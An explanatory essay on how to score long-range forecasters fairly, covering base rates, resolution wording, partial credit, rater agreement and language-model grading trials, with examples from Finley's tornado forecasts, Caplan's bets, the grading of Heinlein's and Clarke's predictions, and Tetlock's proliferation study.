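# How to score long-range forecasters fairly when some predictions are easy

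## Why a count of correct predictions misleads

Forecast evaluation judges people or methods by comparing their predictions with what happened. Meteorologists call this verification and have argued about how to do it since the nineteenth century. The simplest way is to divide the number of predictions that came true by the number made. That works tolerably well when the predictions are about equally hard, but long-range predictions almost never are. A list of forecasts for the next thirty years may include both "computers will get cheaper" and "people will live on Mars", and a plain count gives one point for either if it comes true.

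### Finley's tornadoes

The trouble with counting came into the open in 1884. J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, had spent March, April and May of that year predicting tornadoes. Twice a day he rated each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States as favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes, usually for the next eight hours. In July he published his results, with more than 95% of the forecasts correct. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, a history of the episode, pools them into one table:

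| | Tornado seen | No tornado seen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley correctly forecast a tornado 28 times and no tornado 2,680 times, so he was right in 2,708 of 2,803 forecasts, or 96.6%. Two months later the geologist Grove Karl Gilbert replied in the same journal that anybody could do better by saying "no tornado" every time, without looking at a weather map. That forecaster would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%. The gain comes entirely from Finley's tornado warnings, in the top row of the table. They were wrong 72 times and right 28 times, so replacing them all with "no tornado" loses 28 correct forecasts and gains 72.

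Gilbert complained that Finley had classed occurrence and non-occurrence together "as of equal difficulty" (reprinted in Halbert 2021, *Library Series*). According to Murphy, the mathematician M. H. Doolittle thought the mistake was averaging different kinds of prediction at all, and that correcting the average for chance afterwards only made its worthlessness harder to see. Doolittle's objection is more worrying for anyone grading a futurist, because a book about the next half-century mixes dozens of kinds of prediction, while Finley mixed only two.

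None of this means that Finley knew nothing about tornadoes. One followed 28% of his tornado forecasts and only 0.9% of his "no tornado" forecasts, against 1.8% of all the forecasts together. A warning from Finley therefore meant that a tornado was about fifteen times likelier than usual, while the blanket "no tornado" would never have warned anybody. In the eight-hour forecasts for May he even won on the plain count. Eight of his ten warnings came true, and he was right 550 times out of 558 where the blanket forecast would have been right 544 times. (Gilbert had written that the blanket forecast won in every period. By the counts in Murphy's table, it lost this one.)

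The percentage could therefore make Finley look either better or worse than he was. Someone who saw only the 96.6% would have thought him nearly infallible, but might have thought him worse than useless after seeing the 98.2%. Better scores were available within months, though they gave different results. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Gilbert's score gave Finley 0.216 and one by the philosopher C. S. Peirce gave him 0.523.

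### The terms

The *hit rate* is the share of graded predictions that came true, which in Finley's table is 96.6%. Meteorologists often use the same phrase for the share of actual tornadoes that the forecaster predicted. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, an Australian reference page on verification, uses it in that sense and puts Finley's figure at 28 out of 51, or 55%.

A *base rate* is how often events of a given kind happen over a given period. Tornadoes appeared in 1.8% of Finley's cases. Finding a base rate requires a *reference class*, a set of similar past cases, and the choice of set can matter more than the arithmetic. H. A. Hazen, another contributor to the Finley debate, pointed out that a tornado is much more likely on the fifty or so days of the year with favourable weather than on an ordinary day. The same place can therefore have two valid base rates, depending on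 which days are counted.

The *baseline forecast* is the probability that a simple method, or an informed contemporary, would have given when the prediction was made. The meteorologist H. H. Clayton had the idea by 1889. Clayton argued that everyone ought to know their local climate, so forecasts have value only where they do better than stating well-known climatic facts. Clayton also wanted those facts to come from earlier years, not the period under examination. This is fair to the forecaster, because nobody in March 1884 knew that the spring would bring 51 tornadoes. The *difficulty* of a correct prediction is how far it departs from the baseline forecast, and *skill* is accuracy beyond the baseline forecast's on the same questions.

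Always predicting "no tornado" produces a high hit rate without any skill, but skilled forecasts can also have a low hit rate. The three-month outlooks of the US Climate Prediction Center are right about 40% of the time or less. They choose among three outcomes, so 40% is better than the one third expected from guessing.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster calls events 70% likely, about 70% of them happen. Calibration is desirable, but it is not the same as skill. A forecaster who gave every district a 1.8% chance of a tornado every time would have been almost perfectly calibrated that spring, but the forecasts would not have shown where or when a tornado was more likely.

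The *horizon* is the time between a prediction and the deadline for judging it. Finley's horizons were only hours long, so he could collect results for 2,803 predictions in three months.

### Twenty-three bets out of twenty-three

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, has a more recent record with the same problem. He bets on public questions and publishes a list of his bets. When the statistician Andrew Gelman discussed the list in *Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment*, 23 bets had come due and Caplan had won them all. The forecasting platform Metaculus still listed him without a loss in *The Bryan Caplan Collection* (2024).

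Caplan won all 23 of his bets, but how impressive that is depends on how safe they looked when he made them. If each bet had been a coin flip, the chance of winning all 23 would be about one in 8.4 million, so luck alone is not a plausible explanation. If he had a 95% chance of winning each bet, the chance of winning them all would be 31%. At 90% it would be 9%, and at 80% about 0.6%. The hit rate is the same in every case, so it can't show how safe the bets were.

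In the first entry in *My Complete Bet Inventory*, Caplan bet $200 against $1 that Ron Paul would not be the next US president. At those odds he needed to be right 99.5% of the time just to break even, and the win counts as one of the 23. Most of the other bets were at even odds, so those wins are harder to dismiss. Gelman attributes the record to Caplan's "good judgment on what pitches to swing at". He says people come to Caplan with strong and unrealistic opinions, which Caplan turns into bets. Gelman still thinks the record is a great one, and would have been impressed by 21 out of 23.

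Even odds provide a rough baseline, because the opponent has put money on a probability of about a half, but the opponent is not always an informed contemporary. In the inventory that Caplan (2016) posted, one man bet at even odds that Ted Cruz would win the Republican nomination. A reader of Gelman's blog recalled that 14 candidates were still in the race at the time and that the press was calling Donald Trump the front runner. Caplan's win shows that he judged Cruz's chances better than his opponent did, but it is little evidence that he judged them better than a well-informed person would have.

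Caplan has a reply in Econlib's *What a Bet Shows*, written when his record was 14 out of 14. He concedes that a single bet proves next to nothing, but argues that a betting record is more like a tennis ranking, since people who keep winning against any challenger do it by skill. He adds that the evidence is stronger when bettors have promised to bet on any public statement they make or else retract it. That promise limits picking and choosing, but the bettor still decides which statements to make. A reader commenting on an Econlib post objected in January 2020 that Caplan picks his opponents, while tennis players in a tournament do not. One of Gelman's readers added that nobody knows how many bets Caplan has declined.

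The Econlib post includes a rough baseline, which is rare. Its author, another economics blogger, guessed at a personal score of perhaps 16 out of 20, compared with Caplan's 20 out of 20. If a sensible observer would get 80% of bets like these right, they would score a perfect 20 about once in 90 attempts, and Caplan's record would be good evidence of skill. If the right figure was 95%, they would do so more than a third of the time. Although the baseline is only one blogger's guess, it helps readers interpret the record.

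Caplan's account of his own method suggests that his bets tend to be safer ones. In *Why I Think I Win My Bets*, he says he starts from long-run averages, treats the latest news as a distraction, and looks for people who are exaggerating. Before a bet on unemployment, he looked at all the figures since 1948 and assumed that the future would resemble them. This is a sound use of base rates, and many pundits would do better if they copied it, but someone who always bets on continuity will not predict a break from the past.

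Caplan's bets on AI test that weakness. In *AI Bet!*, he estimates that at least 95% of new technologies overpromise and underdeliver, and on that basis he bets that no AI will do well on his economics exams by January 2029. ChatGPT had just earned a D on one, but models have improved so much since then that he will probably lose. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes another bet, which runs for 20 years. Caplan reports that Karnofsky accepts he would have lost the same bet in every earlier 20-year period of human history. Both men accept the base rate, but they disagree about whether the past is the right reference class.

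### Looking good without skill

There are three ways to run up a high hit rate without any skill: predicting near-certainties, wording claims loosely, and counting only the hits.

Near-certainties are easy to find, and some markets offer many of them. *Betting on Hope* (Carlson, 2026) quotes a Bloomberg analysis which found that, in around half the trading volume on the prediction market Kalshi since the start of 2025, one side was seeking a return of at least 1,000%. At a fair price, a bet with that return wins at most one time in eleven. Whoever takes the other side therefore wins at least ten times in eleven, a hit rate of 91%, without needing to know anything beyond the market price. Many of the traders on that side are sophisticated, but the evidence for their skill would have to be their profits rather than their hit rate.

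Loose wording is harder to spot. Clayton complained in 1891 that graders marked forecasts as fully right or fully wrong without regard to how vague they were. In the extreme case, a prediction that something "may" happen is true whatever happens. Even when a prediction is precise, people can disagree about what its success shows. In 2008 Caplan bet that no large country would leave the European Union before January 1, 2020. Britain voted to leave in 2016, but negotiations dragged on, and it left 30 days after Caplan had won. One reader of his newsletter, Bet On It, called the win a technicality. Another replied that losing would have been the technicality, since the real dispute was over whether the EU was about to collapse. A third thought that one country's departure was a very bad test of that. But they all agree that Caplan won the bet, which they might not have done if he had merely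 said that the EU would hold together.

Forecasters can count only their correct predictions without meaning to deceive anyone. A writer who makes 300 predictions and gets 15 right can list the 15 on a book jacket. Readers rarely look up the other 285, and the writer may sincerely have forgotten them. Even a published percentage, such as the 86% often claimed for the futurist Ray Kurzweil, is only as reliable as the list of predictions used to calculate it.

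These problems get worse as the horizon lengthens. Finley had thousands of forecasts to score from one season, while Caplan's 23 bets took well over a decade to resolve. Someone who predicts thirty years ahead may live to see only one or two rounds of results. With so few results, a forecaster who predicts only what is 95% certain may never have the miss that would reveal this strategy. Long-range predictions also tend to share assumptions, so ten that all depend on cheap computing are closer to one independent prediction than to ten.

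Feedback also comes late. One wager in Caplan's 2016 inventory, on civil war in Europe, runs until the end of 2045. Over decades, people forget what a loose phrase originally meant, and they quote the successful predictions and stop mentioning the failed ones. An unfinished record can make a forecaster look too good even when nobody hides anything. Several readers of Gelman's blog and Caplan's newsletter expect Caplan to lose a bet on global temperatures, but that bet does not end until the late 2020s, and until then his tally shows no defeats.

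Old predictions also tend to lack probabilities. Murphy traces the first published weather forecasts with numerical uncertainty to 1906, but most writers about the distant future have never included it. Someone who wrote in a 1970 book that something "will" happen may have been 60% sure or 99% sure, so a grader cannot check calibration. The grader also has to reconstruct the baseline forecast decades later, already knowing the outcome.

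### The order of work

A fair grader therefore starts by establishing what each prediction said, down to an event, a threshold and a date, preferably before looking up the outcome. The grader then estimates how likely the event looked to an informed person at the time. This estimate must be based on the exact wording, because "the EU will hold together" and "no large member will leave before 2020" have different probabilities. The grader can use it as a baseline for scoring the forecaster, so that "no tornado" on a quiet day gets almost no credit and a correct tornado warning gets a good deal. Comparing forecasters comes last, because they will seldom have answered the same questions. Caplan's 23 wins cannot be compared with another person's 12 out of 20 until someone has worked out how hard each set was.

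## Turning statements into claims that can be graded

Few people who write about the distant future expect anyone to grade them. They hedge, leave out dates and write for effect. Their predictions usually fall short of a *resolvable claim*, which is a statement with an event, a threshold and a date that informed graders would settle the same way. A grader can often get from one to the other, but the choices along the way move the final percentage, sometimes by a lot. A fixed order of work helps to keep the outcomes from influencing those choices:

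1. Choose the body of text before looking up any outcomes.
2. Pull out every prediction in it, or a random sample.
3. Split statements that make several predictions at once.
4. Record when the author made each prediction and when it falls due.
5. Write down what would count as success.
6. Give the claims to several raters who do not know whose they are.

### Choosing and splitting the statements

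For *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), the US Army researchers Kott and Perconti searched the literature for forecasts from the 1990s about warfare in 2020. They chose five sources, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel. They left out a 1992 assessment because its author had not said when its predictions would come true. They admired those predictions, so leaving them out makes the selection rule easier to trust.

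The five sources yielded 81 statements, few enough to grade them all. For a writer with a thousand predictions, grading a random sample of 100 would estimate the hit rate to within about ten percentage points, which is far better than grading a long list of predictions people happen to remember.

Many statements contain several predictions. In a 1986 book, Arthur C. Clarke wrote that by 2019 robots would be exploring the oceans, doing heavy construction, fighting crime, inspecting nuclear plants, serving as companions and going into space as astronauts. Arb, a research consultancy that graded the science fiction writers Clarke, Isaac Asimov and Robert Heinlein, listed these jobs separately in its spreadsheet and marked the first four right and the companions wrong. Clarke's sentence would be false if graded as a single claim, because one part failed, but splitting it adds four hits and one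 miss to his record.

Splitting tells readers more, so it is usually the better choice. But a long list then outweighs a bold prediction that stands alone. A grader can correct for this by letting the parts of a sentence share one point, which would give Clarke 0.8 for those five jobs. If the author clearly committed to the whole package, though, it should be graded as one claim, because a package is harder to get right. Two independent events with a 50% chance each will both happen only a quarter of the time. Joining events with "or" makes a claim easier to get right. One of Kott and Perconti's statements is that a tank, a gun or a mortar will operate unmanned, and any of the three would make it true.

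Predictions that include a cause also need care. Someone who writes that cities will shrink because of video calls has predicted an event and a reason for it. In *Futurist predictions*, the programmer Dan Luu gave futurists credit for events that happened in ways they had not foreseen, and noted that a stricter reading would have lowered their scores. Marking the event and the reason separately would show how the forecaster did on each.

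### Dates and deadlines

The date of a prediction is easy to get wrong. Arb lists Clarke's forecast of "robot explorers dotted all over Mars" under 1949, with the novel *The Sands of Mars*, and gives it a deadline of 1983. But Clarke promised the robots before the story was "twice its present age". If a story from 1949 would reach that age in 1983, it was 17 years old when Clarke wrote the line, in about 1966. That makes the horizon 17 years, not Arb's 34. Arb's grade of "wrong" still stands, but the prediction was less daring than it looks in the spreadsheet, because a probe had already flown past Mars in 1965.

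If the author gave no deadline, the grader can set the claim aside or supply a date. Arb gave undated claims in several of Clarke's books a deadline 37 years after the date of writing. In 1950 Clarke suggested turning empty rocket stages into gliders that would steer themselves back to the launch site. Arb set the deadline at 1987 and marked the claim wrong, noting that the DC-X, an experimental reusable rocket, would have earned it partial credit if it had come four years earlier. Using the same horizon for every undated claim stops the grader from picking a convenient date for each one, but the results for dated and undated claims should still be reported separately, because the forecaster never agreed to the supplied deadlines.

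Some graders allow leeway around a stated date. Kott and Perconti describe a 2013 study by Fye and coworkers that counted a forecast as correct if the event came within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the stated date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2010 would therefore succeed if the event came between 2004 and 2016. On a 37-year horizon the leeway is 11 years, enough for Clarke's partly credited forecast to count as correct. Proportional leeway seems reasonable, since nobody can predict the exact month of an event forty years away. But it also makes the claim easier to satisfy, so any estimate of how likely the claim looked at the time has to use the same window.

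A grader should also wait for the deadline. Kott and Perconti published their grades in 2018, two years before the forecasts were due, so a technology they marked as missing could still have arrived on time.

### The clairvoyance test

Decision analysts test a claim's wording by imagining a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the world up to the deadline, except what the author meant. The wording is clear enough if this person could still settle the claim.

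Only some of the predictions in Clarke's 1986 book pass the clairvoyance test. One that passes is that "everyday passengers will sail along at Mach 2" in 2019, which the clairvoyant can immediately say did not happen. The prediction that "nearly every American home will have some kind of home video player" passes once the grader puts a number on "nearly every", say 90%. Clarke also wrote that AI in 2019 would "be flirting with the beginnings of human-level abilities". This fails because a clairvoyant who knew everything AI could do that year would still have to ask what counts as flirting. Arb gave it partial credit, commenting "Not right but not totally wrong". Clarke's remark that people should start worrying about "a higher level of values" for military robots doesn't describe an event. Arb called it "almost too vague to mean anything" but marked it right.

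Luu objects to several of Arb's grades on these grounds. One statement that Arb scored "unambiguously right" was that the computer's ability to foster human creativity "may well be utilized to its fullest". Luu would not grade it, because no outcome could show it to be false. That seems correct. A grader could assign "may well" a probability, perhaps 60%, but the grader would be choosing that number, and "to its fullest" would still have no threshold. Luu also found that Arb gave full marks to several questions about what computers might do to professional sports.

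Kott and Perconti removed hedges from the statements they graded. A statement that a technology might be available by 2020, if research went well, became a statement that it would be available by 2020. This makes the claims uniform and easy to grade, but a cautious author is then marked fully right or fully wrong about something he or she only called possible. A grader who removes hedges should keep the original wording beside the new version so that readers can see how much has changed.

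The fair way to grade a conditional claim is to score it only if its condition came true and void it otherwise. "If Congress pays for it, astronauts will reach Mars by 2000" is not a prediction about what will happen if Congress does not pay. In formal logic, an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, so a grader who followed that rule would count predictions as correct whenever their conditions were not met.

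Once the wording is settled, the grader writes a resolution rule. Kott and Perconti used one rule for all 81 claims. A technology counted if, by 2020, somebody in any technologically developed country had built a complete system and proved it in tests, offered it for sale, or put it to use, even experimentally. They did not require success on real missions, since that depends on whether there is a war. The rule is clear, but it is generous to some claims. For example, the claim that a robotic ground vehicle will be used as a scout would pass if such a vehicle were on sale, even if no army had bought one.

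Forecasters can be unclear even about how much they are claiming. In *The Year 2000*, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations and wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates. A review by the foundation Open Philanthropy considers two readings. Kahn and Wiener may have expected 90 to 95 of the innovations by 2000, or they may have meant that 90 to 95 of them each had a "great likelihood", perhaps 65 to 90%, of arriving by 2100. The second reading implies roughly 60 to 85 successes and allows another century for them. The reviewer leans towards the first because of the text that follows the list, and the same record looks much worse under that reading.

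### Heinlein's front door

The most disputed wording in this literature comes from Heinlein. In 1949 he drew up a list of predictions for the year 2000, which *Galaxy* magazine printed in 1952. The first was "Interplanetary travel is waiting at your front door — C.O.D." (cash on delivery), to which he added: "It's yours when you pay for it." The line has at least four possible meanings:

| What Heinlein was promising by 2000 | Grade |
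|---|---|
| Ordinary customers can buy a trip to another planet | Wrong |
| People have travelled to another planet, whoever paid | Wrong |
| Spacecraft of some kind have reached another planet | Right |
| Only money stands in the way of sending people | No plain fact settles it |

*Why Was Heinlein So Wrong?* (Babelniche, 2012) answers "Nope" to Heinlein's prediction about space travel, and *Sci-Fi Writer Robert Heinlein Imagines the Year 2000 in 1949* (Open Culture, 2013) doesn't list it among his successes. In *Robert Heinlein's Famous Predictions* (2007), the novelist John C. Wright took Heinlein to mean that no technical obstacle remained, and gave the prediction a B. Wright argued partly that the opposite prediction would look absurd today, and that a British Astronomer Royal was still calling space travel "utter bilge" in 1956. Those are good reasons to think the prediction was difficult,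 but they have no bearing on whether it came true, and the B combines difficulty and accuracy in a single grade.

Arb read Heinlein's line as a forecast of commercial travel and marked it wrong. Arb had done the grading for Karnofsky's essay *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), and a reader called simon challenged this reading in the comments, arguing that the line meant the technology would be there for anyone willing to fund it. Arb's data collector replied that people use "C.O.D." for ordinary consumer goods, so "you" must be a customer and not a government. The reader answered that Heinlein would not have needed the second sentence if he had meant that the trip would be cheap.

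Heinlein's 1966 comment, "And now we are paying for it and the cost is high", does not settle the question. It suggests that government spending counted, as simon had thought. But as simon also saw, it counts against the prediction, because the money was being spent and nobody had gone to another planet. Later comments are weak evidence anyway, since an author who has seen part of the outcome has a motive to choose the reading that fits it.

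The surrounding text is better evidence of what a forecaster meant. Heinlein had also written that space travel would come "not fifty years from now, but much sooner", and Arb marked this wrong because it assumed he meant mass travel. At first simon thought that unfair to someone writing eight years before Sputnik. Then simon found a copy of the original, where the line came in the middle of a discussion of old people's hospitals on the Moon, which made Arb's reading much more plausible. Arb had also marked Heinlein right for predicting that a continent-wide electronic "brain" would control all aircraft, apparently because autopilots exist. Although simon thought this prediction was clearly wrong, the data collector agreed only to change the grade to "ambiguous".

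Arb put the statements online with their grades and paid readers for each error they found. These corrections would have been impossible if it had published only percentages. If a statement can still be read two ways after the grader checks the context, the grader can grade both readings and report the range.

### Near misses and partial credit

A prediction can come true late, to a lesser degree, or in a different form than the author described. Arb gave 2 points for a clear hit, 1 for a near miss or an ambiguous case, and 0 for a clear failure. Karnofsky left out the 1-point predictions when calculating accuracy. Luu would drop the ambiguous cases but count the near misses as wrong.

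The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose two forecasters make 50 predictions each:

| Treatment of near misses | Forecaster A: 20 right, 20 near misses, 10 wrong | Forecaster B: 25 right, 5 near misses, 20 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 20 of 30 = 67% | 25 of 45 = 56% |
| Half credit | 30 of 50 = 60% | 27.5 of 50 = 55% |
| Counted as wrong | 20 of 50 = 40% | 25 of 50 = 50% |

A is well ahead if the grader drops near misses and well behind if the grader counts them as wrong. Dropping them is the hardest option to defend, because it removes predictions that A made and did not get right. The simplest safeguard is to publish all three counts, as the State of AI Report does for its own forecasts, so readers can see both the 48% for full hits and the 57% with half credit.

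Kott and Perconti used a finer scale, with values of about 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 between "not true at all" and "entirely true". They argue that over thirty years a technology may arrive with only one of its two predicted functions because nobody wants the other any more, and that calling this a failure would be too harsh. The argument is reasonable, but a grader who also has to estimate how likely the prediction was has no clear way to say how likely it was to be 0.75 true. Writing a strict and a loose version of the claim in advance, and grading each as true or false, works better. The loose version should earn less credit because it was more likely from the start.

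### The share that nobody can grade

Some statements will fail the clairvoyance test however hard the grader works on them. It is right to exclude them from the accuracy figure, but the report is misleading if it doesn't mention them. Suppose a writer made 100 predictions, of which 60 are too vague to grade and 24 of the other 40 came true. The writer's accuracy is 60%, but only on the 40 graded predictions. If the other 60 had been worded clearly enough to grade, the figure for all 100 could have been anywhere from 24% to 84%. The 40 may also be unrepresentative, since people are often most precise about what they are surest of.

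The share of predictions that can't be graded varies a great deal between authors. Raters in *Assessing Kurzweil* found slightly more than 10% of Ray Kurzweil's predictions impossible to decide, while Luu judged most of Alvin Toffler's too vague to score. Even among questions written to be graded, Metaculus has had to annul about 8%, according to *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026). A grader who manages to score every prediction in a book from the 1960s has probably been guessing what the author meant.

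### Several raters, and how far they agree

One rater's grades cannot show which claims are unclear. Kott and Perconti recruited ten senior Army scientists, who worked independently, rated only claims in their own fields and produced 637 ratings. In the sample they print, eight experts rated the claim about the unmanned tank, gun or mortar. Six gave it 1, one gave it 0.7, and one, who may have been thinking only of tanks, gave it 0. Kott and Perconti then settled each disagreement by taking the prevailing view, giving extra weight to the experts who knew the field best. This is sensible as long as the original ratings remain available.

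Volunteers in a 2020 assessment of Kurzweil's predictions skipped whichever ones they liked, so some predictions received many more votes than others. Luu objects that this makes the pooled votes mean very little. Assigning predictions to raters at random would prevent the imbalance.

Hiding the author's name helps prevent raters from being generous to a favourite or harsh to a rival. Authors do not always grade themselves more leniently than others do. The programmer Steve Yegge gave his own predictions a lower score than Luu did. Some raters will recognise Heinlein's famous lines, but mixing several authors' claims together and rewording them in a common style makes the source harder to recognise. Whoever rewords the claims should not have looked up the outcomes.

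The simplest measure of agreement is the share of claims to which two raters give the same grade. It has the same weakness as Finley's 96.6%, because raters who mark nearly everything right will agree often by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two raters each mark 80% of the claims as right. By chance they would both say "right" 64% of the time and both say "wrong" 4% of the time, so they would agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 84%, kappa is 0.16 divided by 0.32, or 0.5, which is halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that works with more than two raters or with missing ratings. It can also treat "right" against "near miss" as a smaller disagreement than "right" against "wrong". Low agreement usually means the resolution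 rule needs rewriting.

### Extraction and grading by language models

Arb needed about eight person-weeks to do this for its three writers, so handing the work to a language model is appealing. Jonny Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, from early 2025, describes a small trial at Sage, an organisation that builds forecasting tools. Spicer gave OpenAI's o1 model a newspaper article by Asimov and asked it to extract the predictions about technology and grade them on Arb's three-point scale. Arb had found 14 predictions in the article, and the model found 15. Ten of Arb's 14 had a match in the model's list, and 7 of those 10 received the same grade, so the model found and graded half of Arb's predictions as Arb had.

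Two of the four unmatched predictions were about birth rates, which the model may not have classified as technology. The other two were about a space station and a return to the Moon. Spicer thinks the model merged those with other predictions about space, so at least some of the difference comes from how statements were split rather than from careless reading.

The sample is so small that seven out of ten is compatible with a true rate of agreement anywhere from about 40% to 89%. The 70% is also probably too high, because Spicer adjusted the prompt several times to bring the grades closer to Arb's. Spicer reported a single run that seemed representative, but the number of predictions that o1 extracted varied from 12 to 17 between runs, which would change the denominator of any hit rate. There was no second human grader, so nobody knows whether two people would have agreed more often than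 Arb and the model did. The trial supports using a model to draft a list of claims for a person to check, at least for texts with explicit predictions, but it doesn't support publishing a hit rate that no person has checked.

Models have improved greatly since then, and later projects have been much larger, but they tested different things. In *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) had a model grade commenters in 930 ten-year-old threads from a programmers' forum, for about $58. Karpathy prompted the model to find out what had happened and then grade people by name, with no list of claims or resolution rules, which is nearly the reverse of the order above. Some of the top marks in Karpathy's *Hall of Fame* went to sound technical opinions, such as the importance of one security technique, rather than to predictions that could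 have failed. Karpathy reports no check against human graders.

Bosse and colleagues' system wrote 1,499 questions about the last months of 2025 and later graded them with three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, plus a model from Anthropic to break ties. To check the grades, a human expert regraded 100 of the questions, at 13 minutes each, and found four errors. That is impressive, but these were fresh questions with explicit resolution rules and horizons of weeks, so the system never had to work out what someone like Heinlein meant. It also rarely ruled a question ungradable. The expert thought that 3 of the 100 questions needed annulling, which would suggest about 45 in the full set, but the system annulled only 5. The three copies of Gemini would have annulled none, because they tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the source was allowed. For old prose, where far more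 statements are ungradable, a person should decide which ones can be graded.

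## Estimating how hard each prediction was

Once a claim has an event, a threshold and a date, the grader needs a baseline forecast of its probability. The simplest measure of difficulty is 100% minus that baseline. A correct prediction with a baseline of 95% has a difficulty of 5 points, while one with a baseline of 10% has a difficulty of 90. The baseline is hard to find, and every method of finding it fails in some cases.

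A study of international politics makes it possible to compare several methods on the same questions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 to estimate the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged how likely various borders were to change through secession, war or negotiation. The last forecasts came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the forecasts in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024).

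### "Nothing will change"

The simplest baseline is to assume that nothing will change, and in Tetlock's study it was a strong one. Only India and Pakistan, in 1998, and North Korea, in 2006, became declared nuclear powers. Someone who answered "no" to every nuclear question would have been right 41 times out of 42 over five years and 37 out of 42 over 25 years. On borders, the same person would have been right 31 times out of 40 over 25 years.

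Experts on proliferation came down on the right side of 50% in 96% of their forecasts, but always predicting "no change" would have scored about 92%. However, the hit rate does not capture most of what the experts knew. The Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), allows a better comparison. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% earns 0.25.

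| Brier score, 25-year forecasts | "No change" | Base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

On proliferation, the experts' error was less than half that of a "no change" forecast. On borders, experts did no better than non-experts, and both groups did only a little better than the base rate. This is some of the best evidence that anyone can forecast politics 25 years ahead, but it rests on 15 proliferation experts and three countries. Tetlock and colleagues also admit to "loading the methodological dice" by asking easy questions in a placid period.

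"No change" is a poor baseline for anything that changes steadily. Everyone in 1990 expected computers to be faster by 2020, so a forecaster who predicted this showed no skill by beating the baseline. The baseline also gives every change a probability of zero, but no informed person in 1988 would have ruled out change in Pakistan.

### Continuing the trend

For steadily changing quantities, the natural baseline is that the trend continues. A trend line gives only one value for each year, but the grader needs a probability. The grader can estimate it from how far similar extrapolations have missed in the past. Suppose two thirds of earlier twenty-year extrapolations came within 20% of the true value, with misses equally common in both directions. Then a claim that the quantity will at least reach the trend line has a baseline probability of about 50%, and a claim that it will exceed the line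 by at least 20% has a baseline of about 17%.

The weakness of this method is that the grader chooses the data and the curve. In 1986, Clarke predicted that ordinary passengers would be flying at Mach 2 by 2019. A line drawn then through airliner speeds since 1930 would have made this look quite likely, while one starting in 1960 would have shown almost no progress outside Concorde. A grader who knows the outcome can easily pick the line that fits it, so it's best to set the starting year by a rule, such as using all the data available when the author wrote.

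### Reference classes

Wars, inventions and nuclear tests don't follow a steady trend, so graders usually estimate their chances from how often such events happen. Tetlock and colleagues put the 25-year base rate for proliferation at 12%, or 5 out of 42. They calculated it from the same years they were scoring, and point out that this gave the baseline an unfair advantage. An ordinary grader should take the frequency from earlier years, as Clayton wanted.

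The harder problem is deciding what to count. Take the claim, made in 1988, that Pakistan will declare itself a nuclear power within 25 years. Here are three possible reference classes, all counted with hindsight for simplicity:

| Reference class | Declared themselves nuclear powers | Baseline | Difficulty of a correct "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All states, about 200 | 3 | 1.5% | 98.5 points |
| Tetlock's candidates | 5 of 42 | 12% | 88 points |
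| States with an active weapons programme | 2 of 5 | 40% | 60 points |

Using all states as the reference class is hard to defend. Tetlock and colleagues warn that it is easy to shrink a base rate by including countries like Iceland and Fiji, which were never going to build a bomb. The lower base rate makes every correct "yes" seem harder to predict than it was.

The other two classes are both defensible. The candidates include countries such as Sweden and Brazil, which had given up their programmes and were in a very different position from Pakistan. The narrower class is the five countries that Tetlock and colleagues name as having programmes under way: North Korea, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and Libya. These were much more like Pakistan, but there are only five, and two out of five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%. Narrowing the class always involves this trade-off,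 and no formula determines where to stop.

The grader should report difficulty as a range, here 60 to 88 points. The grader should choose the classes before adding up anyone's score, and ideally have a second person choose some independently. If one forecaster outscores another at both ends of the range, the choice of class did not affect their ranking. If the order changes, the grader should say that the evidence does not show who was better.

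### What people said at the time

Forecasts made by informed contemporaries come closest to showing how hard a prediction was. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a reply to commentators by Tetlock and his colleagues, lists average 25-year forecasts for individual countries. Experts gave Pakistan 71%, North Korea 72%, Iran 52% and Taiwan 1%. Non-experts gave them 51%, 52%, 46% and 7%, respectively.

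Against the experts' average, "Pakistan will" has a difficulty of only 29 points, well below the range from the reference classes, because the experts knew things about Pakistan that base rates don't capture. "Iran will not" was harder, at 52 points, since predicting that nothing will happen can be difficult when well-informed people expect something to happen. A grader using the 12% base rate would have ranked the two predictions the other way round, with 88 points for Pakistan and 12 for Iran.

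Expert opinion has its own faults. The experts disagreed widely about Pakistan and Iran, so their average also needs a range around it. They spent only about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of 10%, so 65% of all the answers in the study were zero. A whole generation can also be wrong. In 1963 President Kennedy projected 25 or more nuclear powers, but there were nine in 2023. His figure is still a valid baseline because it reflects what people expected at the time, and someone who predicted fewer than ten in 1963 deserves credit.

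Market prices are dated and backed by real money, but they are less reliable over long horizons. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if people reach Mars within 20 years is trading at 5 cents, and a trader is certain that they won't. Betting against it ties up 95 cents for 20 years to earn 5 cents, which is worse than a savings account. So the trader doesn't bet, and the price stays too high. Crowd forecasts on sites like Metaculus avoid this problem, but they go back only to the 2010s.

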